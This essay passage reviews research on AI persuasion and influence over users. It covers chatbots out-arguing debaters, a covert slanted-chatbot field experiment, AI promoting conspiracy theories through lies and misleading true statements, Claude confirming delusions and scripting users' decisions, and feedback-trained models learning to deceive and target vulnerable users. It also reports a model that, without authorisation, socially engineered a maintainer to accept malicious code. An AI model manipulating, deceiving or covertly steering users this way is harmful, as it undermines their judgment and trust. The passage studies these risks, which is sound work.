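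Requiring an assistant to offer several framings is better than requiring it to be neutral, because nobody has to certify that any one framing is neutral. Bhat and colleagues propose showing alternatives, indicating how each would change the text, and using a sidebar for suggestions that might change the topic. The writer would at least see that she had a choice. But whoever picks the alternatives still controls the agenda, and could pair a strong argument with a weak one. More alternatives also take longer to read, and people in the 2023 experiment saved only 7.5% of their time while taking about 31% of their text from the assistant. On a question with a known answer, a second framing may also be wrong.

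None of these experiments tested whether offering several framings reduces the shift in opinion. There is some evidence for a simpler measure, letting people write first. Naaman turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the AI's version changed readers' impressions of the writer about half as much when the model started from the writer's full paragraph as when it started from bullet points. An assistant could withhold suggestions on a contested issue until the user had written a few sentences, and then offer more than one way to continue. Someone would still have to decide which issues are contested, but a company could more easily publish a list of them than prove that its suggestions were neutral.

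## Chatbots that argue for a policy

A writing assistant influences people while they are composing something, whereas a chatbot can argue with them directly, and they can object, ask for evidence or stop listening. This seems fairer than most ways of changing someone's mind, but it still gives power to whoever decides what the chatbot will argue for. Two teams of researchers measured that power in 2026. In one set of experiments, AI out-argued champion debaters, but in the other, a chatbot that quietly argued with its users for eight weeks barely changed their minds.

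### Against canvassers and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

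The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders shifted it less, although all but the ordinary online workers were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the proposals a week ahead | 6.9 |
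| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the proposals and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Spent about eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI outperformed the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. Coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. By Dahl's measure, replacing a human persuader with an AI added about 0.17 to the persuader's power over an opponent's answer.

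In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity got about 7p more per person than the control conversation did, and the AI got 21p more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, fairly objects that people may decide differently about larger gifts. Few people would say that the AI harmed these donors, although a no-worse-off rule based only on money would forbid all fundraising.

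The AI's lead came from how much it could say. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a version of the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.6. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

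Across the groups and models, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

This casts doubt on the idea that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Thirty-seven claims in 15 minutes is about one every 24 seconds, and nobody can check facts that fast while also writing replies. A speed limit would have removed the AI's advantage over the debaters, though the restricted AI still persuaded people about as much as the debaters did. The limit would also have made the AI much less useful to anyone who wanted a full explanation, so it makes more sense for campaign messages than for a general assistant.

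The experiments tested only text conversations between strangers, and the researchers stopped everyone from pasting in prepared answers, which probably slowed the professionals down. Some other kinds of human persuasion may compare better with chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot running on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video.

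### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In experiments like these, researchers pay people to argue with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues instead wanted to know what a slanted chatbot could do when people used it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the researchers changed anything.

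The researchers then gave 1,422 of them a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everybody. The chatbot had to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. Everyone else kept the ordinary version. After eight weeks, about 500 of this second group had a single conversation, as part of a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

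The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. On a specific proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden argument shifted support by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points. By Dahl's measure, the open conversation's power was 0.21, twice that of the slanted writing assistant. The hidden argument's power was 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

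### Why one conversation beat eight weeks

These results do not contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. The open conversation was the same kind of test as theirs and had a large effect. The hidden instruction was weak for several other reasons.

One reason the effect was smaller than that of the open conversation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with this group, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. But this explains only part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If only those people changed their views, the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations across the group implies a change of about 0.07 (0.034 ÷ 0.51) among them, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered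 more openings for the subject also heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered few, but their views changed no more.

The arguments were also brief. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. People asking about their rent may not have thought much about a remark on social policy.

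An earlier test on the same platform suggests that attention matters more than secrecy. In the third week, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to praise social media to half of them. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the basic-income instruction. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.10. The slant was hidden in both tests, but in this one people had set out to discuss the subject.

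The comparison also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes and cancelled a later survey that would have shown how long it lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the basic-income conversation shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.05 standard deviations, close to that of the hidden instruction.

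Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which few Americans have firm opinions and which fits naturally into conversations about work and money. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, which also come up less often. Abortion, for example, arose in 0.04% of conversations on their platform. But they gave the chatbot a mild instruction, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive or tell it to argue harder and more often.

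The more often a chatbot argues for a policy, the easier its slant is to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which made the news. Even with the mild instruction, people found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

A company can also, more subtly, influence what people ask about. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard anything about basic income, so the researchers put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Within three weeks, the share rose to 60%. Neither feature contained any argument, and both were the same for every user. This is agenda control used to persuade, and a rule against slanted answers would not cover it.

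### What an instruction to be accurate changed

Belief in a false conspiracy theory is a clearer case of harm than a new opinion about basic income, and the facts support one side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it.

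When the researchers allowed the AI to lie, it promoted theories about as well as it debunked them. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one. People thought the AI that promoted theories gave stronger arguments and was more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they half believed.

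The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still debunked theories about as well as before, but its effect when promoting them fell to 4.6 points. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for the theories dropped from 23% to 6%.

Much of the improvement came from the model arguing against theories it was supposed to promote. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because the accurate facts it was presenting led it to argue the opposite. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as before.

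It did this by selecting facts that suggested the wrong conclusion and leaving out the context that would have explained them. Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements, which sentence-by-sentence fact-checking might miss. The paper's comparison of newer models also suggests that lying adds less to persuasion than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 points with 89% false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

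The damage was easy to repair, at least immediately. After the experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. This left belief about six points lower than before the experiment. People also seemed more careful in public than in private. Debunking made them much less willing to post in favour of a theory, while promotion made them only slightly more willing, if at all.

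An accuracy rule works well against conspiracy theories because most of them are false, so an honest advocate soon runs out of true things to say for them. An honest advocate for or against basic income is much less likely to run out. The chatbot in the field experiment could have followed the rule and still told supporters about the cost and opponents about poverty. The rule would also have left the company free to choose the subject, the side and the number of arguments.

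A stricter rule could forbid misleading omissions. It could test whether someone who later learned what the AI left out would change their mind again. An AI that misleads people with true statements would usually fail this test, but so would nearly every one-sided speech on a real controversy, because hearing the other side often changes people's minds. The rule therefore has to depend on the AI's role. A lawyer may present one side because everybody in court knows whom she represents and someone else will speak for the other. A general assistant usually appears to be answering on the user's behalf, so leaving out the other side is closer to a breach of trust.

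*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) points out that efforts to reduce harm have concentrated on the outcomes of persuasion, and proposes also examining how it works. The basic-income experiment supports this proposal. Nobody can say whether its participants ended up with better or worse opinions, but it is easy to say what would be objectionable about a company using the same method on its customers.

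### Looking for the effect outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the AI persuasion seen in experiments has not appeared outside them. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much engagement from a real audience.

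The election results are the weakest part of this case. The Republicans used advertising rather than conversation, and nobody knows how they would have done without the advertising. A polling error of four percentage points could also hide a shift of one point.

The reply rate is much better evidence, because it measures how many people reply at all, a step that experiments leave out. If everyone who replied had moved as much as the people in the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would have gained fewer than four supporters for every thousand voters it texted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods,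 which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

Linch describes a striking result from outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users did. They also lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. The result fits the view that getting people's attention is the main obstacle to persuading them, since everyone on that forum had asked for an argument. Even so, Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible elsewhere, and guesses that current systems are somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness.

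AI can also do damage that would never show up in an election result, by persuading one well-placed person. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a model trying to solve a security challenge used social engineering, without authorisation, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

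Tadepalli's claim therefore holds for campaigns and covert operations that have to find an audience, but it applies less to the maker of a popular assistant, who already has one. Velez and colleagues offer the best evidence on that case, and it is mostly reassuring. They cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation. This could change as people ask AI more of their questions.

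### Whether arguing back is enough

Losing an honest argument does not make someone less free. On Pettit's account, a good argument is not interference. An AI that openly gives people true and relevant reasons doesn't dominate them just because it argues better than a canvasser.

The power to secretly change what an assistant argues for is different, because the assistant's users have no control over it. But if a hidden instruction can shift support by only about a percentage point, the power over any one user is slight, even if the shift could decide a close vote. Comparing that user to the slave with the kind master would be an exaggeration.

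When many people talk to the same model, the company that runs it can also change what they all hear by editing one instruction. A party that wants 10,000 canvassers to adopt a new line has to tell all of them, and some will refuse, soften the message or call a journalist. The hidden text about basic income was a single paragraph, and it shaped more than 90,000 sessions without anyone having to make another decision.

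Hackenburg and colleagues add that the company could tip a contest openly, by deciding which positions its model will argue for. Suppose two campaigns in a referendum can both afford the best model, but the company lets it argue for only one of them. The other has to rely on canvassers, who move people about six points less per conversation. Giving everyone equal access to the model would not prevent this.

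People can answer a chatbot, unlike a poster, but this does not seem to protect them much. Simon describes a large study in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than fixed messages. People may also make little use of the chance to reply. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening with an AI that some of them thought was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

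Arguing back against a canvasser or a chatbot gives people some control only if their objections can reach someone able to change the instructions. A canvasser who hears the same objection at every door can tell the campaign that its policy is unpopular. A user who refuted the chatbot's case for basic income would not have changed its instruction, and it would have made the same case to the next user.

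People's reactions also don't reliably show whether they were persuaded in a way that respected their judgment. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a manipulated person feels "played" and, on reflection, cannot make sense of their own motives. But people in the debating experiments felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and those misled about conspiracy theories trusted AI more afterward. Even correct persuasion may do little to improve judgment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations corrected people's beliefs but did not build a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

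A rule could require chatbots that argue to say on whose behalf they are arguing, and forbid a general assistant to take a side on a public controversy unless the user asks. This would have covered the basic-income experiment. Outside auditors could enforce the rule by sending the assistant ordinary questions and looking for subjects that come up too often. They would need to pose as users with different opinions, because a chatbot that argues against each user's view may look balanced on average. The rule could also require a company whose model argues one side of a policy question to let it argue the other. The company would still have to decide which questions should be argued from both sides, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that not all of them qualify.

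## Assistants that shape what their users value

A rule that lets an assistant take sides only when its user asks does not protect people who keep asking. Some ask whether they were right to shout at a sister, or what to text someone they are dating. The answers may influence what these people care about as well as what they believe, even if nobody has given the assistant a hidden instruction to influence them.

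### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company was studying its own product. They used three measures:

- A conversation could distort beliefs if it might leave the user with a false picture of the world. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or invents information.
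- It could distort value judgments if the user hands moral questions to Claude. In a severe case, she does so systematically and says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance.
- It could distort actions if the user hands over decisions or tasks that express her values, such as writing a message to end a relationship. In a severe case, she does this with many decisions in several areas of life.

All three give a conversation a high score if it is the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgments or actions, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and also explains the illness to her. The doctor could easily override what the patient wants, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

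To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models do the rating. One model removed conversations where the question was barely relevant, such as requests for technical help, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a human's "moderate" and the model's "severe" as agreement.

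In its summary, Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. The estimate for actions is the least reliable because moderate cases of potentially distorted action were about 50 times as common as severe ones. If the model had wrongly rated just 2% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would account for every severe case. Even at these low rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

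Personal subjects carried much more risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure. The share was about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, Claude's most common use.

In these conversations, Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already suspected than made things up, which it seldom did. When some users said that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others asked Claude to judge a partner, and it called him "toxic" or "narcissistic". In some conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude repeatedly wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them.

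The users had usually asked for what Claude gave them, and few pushed back. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged. That description is convenient for Anthropic, which decides how readily Claude complies, but it does fit the conversations.

The researchers also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users seemed, often from their own statements of regret, to have acted against their values or adopted a moral judgment that was not really theirs. But it stayed above average where they had come to believe something false. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated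 a more cautious reply.

Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether anyone's values had changed. They looked at one conversation at a time and could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user noticed it and said so. They found no confirmed case in the main sample. Their definition of distortion also compares a person's judgments with her own values, so if a year of conversations had changed those values, her judgments would still match them and would not count as distorted.

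### Training on approval

If people like having an assistant make their judgments for them, training it to win their approval could teach it to do this more often. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested an extreme version of this. They had a small language model talk to users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that earned a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging simulated therapy clients to take drugs or steal if they wanted to, and telling customers that a failed flight booking had gone through.

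In another version, only 2% of the therapy clients rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise those clients from their background details and gave everybody else good advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, did not change.

Filtering out harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some cases. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A rule against false statements would not have prevented this either.

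Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of them unrealistically easy to please. A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company soon rolled the update back. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

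*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human approval makes a model more sycophantic, and by how much. In this training, a model learns to give answers that score well with a program imitating human preferences. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if, among the answers the model would already give, those that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than those that do not. This gap can arise even if the people who rate the answers only slightly prefer ones that agree with the user.

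The preference for agreement does seem slight. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the weakest effect, the two figures were almost equal. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

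Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The researchers attribute more of the sycophancy to earlier stages, including the example conversations that developers choose for a model to imitate.

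Approval therefore looks like a smaller cause of ordinary sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. That does not rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, which depended on the model having information about each user. A model has much less information about anonymous annotators. Information about the user can also increase sycophancy without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

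Sharma and colleagues ran a similar check at Anthropic. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had one of the company's preference-scoring programs pick the best. The answers it picked took over people's judgment about as often as the answers in general did, so the scoring neither favoured nor penalised this behaviour.

### Earlier, present or later preferences

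Approval has another weakness, which would remain even if everyone hated flattery. If an assistant changes what a user wants, she will then rate it according to her new wants.

Micah Carroll, who led the feedback experiments with Marcus Williams, had already set out this problem with other colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI in their model maximises a sum of scores, one for each step:

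Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here *a* is the AI's action, *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after it, and θ is the person's state of mind when scoring. Most methods of training AI treat θ as fixed. If the AI can change θ, someone has to decide which θ to use.

Their main example is Bob. Each day, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores a day of conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at +10. One day of them makes him a believer, and he then scores another day of them at +100 and a day without them at −100. If the AI leaves him alone for a day, he returns to his original scores. The totals over three days are as follows.

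| Preferences the AI serves | Conspiracy theories every day | Leaving Bob alone | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's earlier ones | −300 | +30 | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 | Converts him |
| Those he ends up with | +300 | +30 | Converts him |

Serving the preferences Bob has each day rewards converting him, because two good days outweigh one bad one. If the AI planned only two days ahead, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20, so it would leave him alone. But short planning doesn't always remove the problem, since clickbait brings an immediate reward and disappoints people later. Serving the preferences Bob ends up with is worse, because it would reward converting him even if there were only one day.

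Relying on Bob's earlier preferences is not safe if he starts out as a believer, because the AI would then have to keep him one and pull him back if he began to drift away. Earlier preferences can also lead someone into a life he hates. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and then keep him writing.

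The sums make sense only if a point means the same to Bob and the believer, and there is no agreed way to check that. One might object that if the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist truly horrifies Bob, he should score it at −1,000, and then no three-day total could justify converting him. But the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and the two could keep raising them forever.

Carroll and colleagues then keep Bob's numbers but change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. After exercising, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let the AI convert Bob. Since the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only the numbers can permit one and forbid the other.

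One of the eight formulas Carroll and colleagues compare is much more cautious. It allows the AI to act only if every successive version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. This no-worse-off rule protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana. The researchers conclude that developers face a trade-off between being too cautious and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable.

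### Who may speak for someone's real interests

People who study power have argued since the 1970s about Lukes's claim that power can prevent grievances by shaping what people want. If he is right, people who report no grievance may still have one, and someone else has to identify it. Critics call this paternalism, because an observer who is allowed to overrule what people say they want, in the name of their real interests, can justify almost any interference with them.

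Anthropic's classifiers put the company in the observer's position. A user who tells Claude that it has opened her eyes has no complaint, but the classifier may record her conversation as a severe case. Sharma and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by measuring people against their own values rather than a list of good ones. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own judgment, "however well-intentioned" it is. This principle restrains the AI, but it does not help an observer identify which values are really the user's, and those are seldom visible in a conversation.

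Lukes's answer was to look at what people do when the power over them weakens. For example, many members of India's lowest castes, who might seem to accept their rank, converted to more egalitarian religions when they had the chance. The regrets in Anthropic's data are similar evidence. Without an outsider having to inform them of their real interests, some users told Claude, in effect, "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had drafted.

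In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave a different reason to doubt people's contentment. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive, meaning that people come to want less because they cannot get more, without noticing that this is why. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less does not have an adaptive preference in this sense, because she chose the change. Elster's test is less paternalistic than it might seem, since it depends on how a preference arose and not on whether the preference is good.

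Elster also objected to Lukes that people can resign themselves to their situation without any ruler arranging it. Some users in the study treated Claude as a romantic partner and said they could not find anyone in real life. If they came to think human partners were overrated, this might well be an adaptive preference, even though Anthropic had never tried to produce it.

Not every adaptive preference is a sign that something is wrong. A dancer who takes up teaching after an injury and comes to prefer it has adapted to what is possible, and few people would call her mistaken. In 2009, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal can separate these from the rest.

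It is more practical to examine how a change in users' values came about than to apply the more demanding test of what they would want if they knew everything and thought about it calmly. Nobody can get into that state, so a company would have to guess the answer, which is the paternalism the critics feared.

### Testing how a preference changed

Three questions about the process can help determine whether an assistant changed a user's values legitimately. Was she informed about the facts and about what was influencing her? Can she reverse the change, and what she did because of it, without undue hardship? After some time away from the influence, does she endorse on reflection both the change and how it happened?

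These questions separate Bob from Diana because they use information that the scores leave out. Diana knows what the trainer is doing and why, can switch it off, and could agree to its nudges when she is rested. The AI converts Bob by telling him false things. Once converted, he endorses the result and would even approve of how it happened, so endorsement alone is a poor test.

The users who thought they were being stalked are a real-life example of the same weakness. They often thanked Claude and went on believing they were being stalked, and some ended relationships or lost money. Only the question about information identifies these cases. It is also the least paternalistic question, because whether the police are following someone is a matter of fact, and an observer can say a user is wrong about it without ranking her values.

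The scripted romantic messages fail for a different reason. The users could read every word before sending it, so in one sense they were well informed. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over an AI-written text does not by itself give someone control over the action it carries out. Nobody can take back a message once the other person has read it, and some senders regretted theirs immediately. Others were probably glad of the help. A shy man whose message got him a date has little reason to tell Claude, so the known cases likely overstate how often people regret such messages.

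Claude's verdicts on people's partners are the hardest to judge. Claude had usually heard only one side of the story, so a user who left her husband because Claude called him a narcissist acted on poor information. But the verdict may be right. A woman whose husband mistreats her may have come to expect nothing better, which is the kind of adaptation Elster described. She may need an outsider to tell her plainly that this is abuse, and an assistant that always answered by asking what she valued could leave her in the same situation. Claude would do better to say what it was relying on, what it had not heard and what would change its mind, and then give its opinion.

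Some users addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Adults sometimes choose to submit to another person, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a disorder. But it still matters whether users are informed when they make this choice and whether they can reverse it. A user who says she cannot live without her master may be unable to leave, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how such reliance can grow.

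Anthropic holds the power in these cases, although there is no sign that it steered anyone towards a particular view. Through training, it decides how readily Claude gives verdicts and writes scripts for everyone who asks. A no-violence rule permits all of this. A no-worse-off rule covers the users who lost money or a relationship, but mostly after the damage is done. A no-setback rule would exempt nearly every case if it allowed preference shaping that the person sought, because the users kept asking.

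A more useful rule would apply to training. It could forbid a company to reward an assistant for approval that users give during a personal decision, and require the company to ask them again some weeks later. Scripted messages would then probably score worse, since users tended to give low ratings once they regretted sending them. The rule would do much less for people with delusions, who still approved of their conversations after acting on them. For them, the company would need someone to check whether what Claude had confirmed was true.

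## An adviser that people come to rely on

A driver who asks an assistant for directions usually gets a good route, so after a while she stops checking it. A year later she follows every turn and can no longer find the way alone, although no single answer harmed her. Adam Oberman of McGill University uses this example in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, an August 2026 mathematical study of an AI that can only give advice. The person in his model can ignore all the AI's advice, and Oberman works out how much power over her the AI can still gain and when it would benefit from trying.

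### How reliance grows

The model runs in rounds. In each one, the adviser sends a message and the person makes a choice. Reliance, written ε, is the share of her choices that follow the advice, and it affects what happens next:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

Here *x* is her situation, *m* is the message and *t* is the round number. T₀ gives the probability of each possible next situation if she does what she would have done anyway, and D gives it if she follows the message. If ε is 0.3, she follows the message three times in ten and otherwise does what she would have done anyway.

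A second equation describes how reliance changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

A person's reliance on the adviser fades by a share δ each round, and each message closes a share η of the gap between her present reliance and full reliance. Oberman assigns a high η to engaging, flattering messages and an η of zero to a plain, helpful answer. If every message has the same η, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), which is one half when η and δ are both 1%.

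### What she can still guarantee

Oberman measures the person's power by the value she can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over π, min over σ, of V(x, ε; π, σ)

V is how well things go for her by her own standards, π is her plan for the choices she makes herself, and σ is the adviser's policy for choosing messages. She picks the plan that gives the highest V if the adviser then sends the messages that hurt her most. Oberman uses his measure of human power to calculate what people lose, while other researchers have proposed such measures as goals for an AI.

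In the worked example, the person chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Left alone, she always does the hard one. A hostile adviser would always recommend the easy one, so if her reliance on the adviser is ε, she can count on only 1 − ε per round.

Suppose that the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task. The person it advises gets the full value of 1 every round, and every harm formula that compares her with a person who has no adviser gives zero. Her guaranteed value is still 1 − ε, because she would keep following the adviser at the same rate if it turned against her. Her position is like that of the slave with the kind master, except that here the unused power can be measured.

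However, the measure only partly matches Pettit's idea. It is based on the worst message the adviser could send, even one that would get the adviser taken to court, whereas Pettit's gentle giant dominates nobody while police and courts restrain him. The measure also falls by the same amount whether reliance comes from flattery or from years of excellent advice, so a fall does not show that anyone did something wrong.

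Oberman also holds reliance fixed when he calculates the guarantee, which assumes that the person never notices that the advice has turned bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The assumption therefore fits advice on whether to forgive a friend, where nobody ever announces the right answer, but it fits driving directions poorly, because a driver knows when she has arrived at the wrong place.

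### Sixty-four small steps

The adviser in the model wants approval. A plain answer earns 1 point of approval in that round, while a reliance-building message is slightly less useful and earns 0.9. Each unit of reliance also adds one point of approval, because Oberman assumes that a person who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher. Each reliance-building message closes 1% of the remaining gap in reliance, and reliance does not fade. The discount factor is 0.95, so the adviser values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now.

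A reliance-building message is then an investment. It costs 0.1 now and raises reliance by 0.01 × (1 − ε), which adds the same amount to approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, one point in every later round is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 points now. The message therefore pays for itself as long as

0.19 × (1 − ε) > 0.1,

which holds until reliance reaches about 0.47. Starting from zero, that takes 64 messages. The adviser sends them all at the beginning, since reliance that it builds early pays for longer, and gives plain answers from then on.

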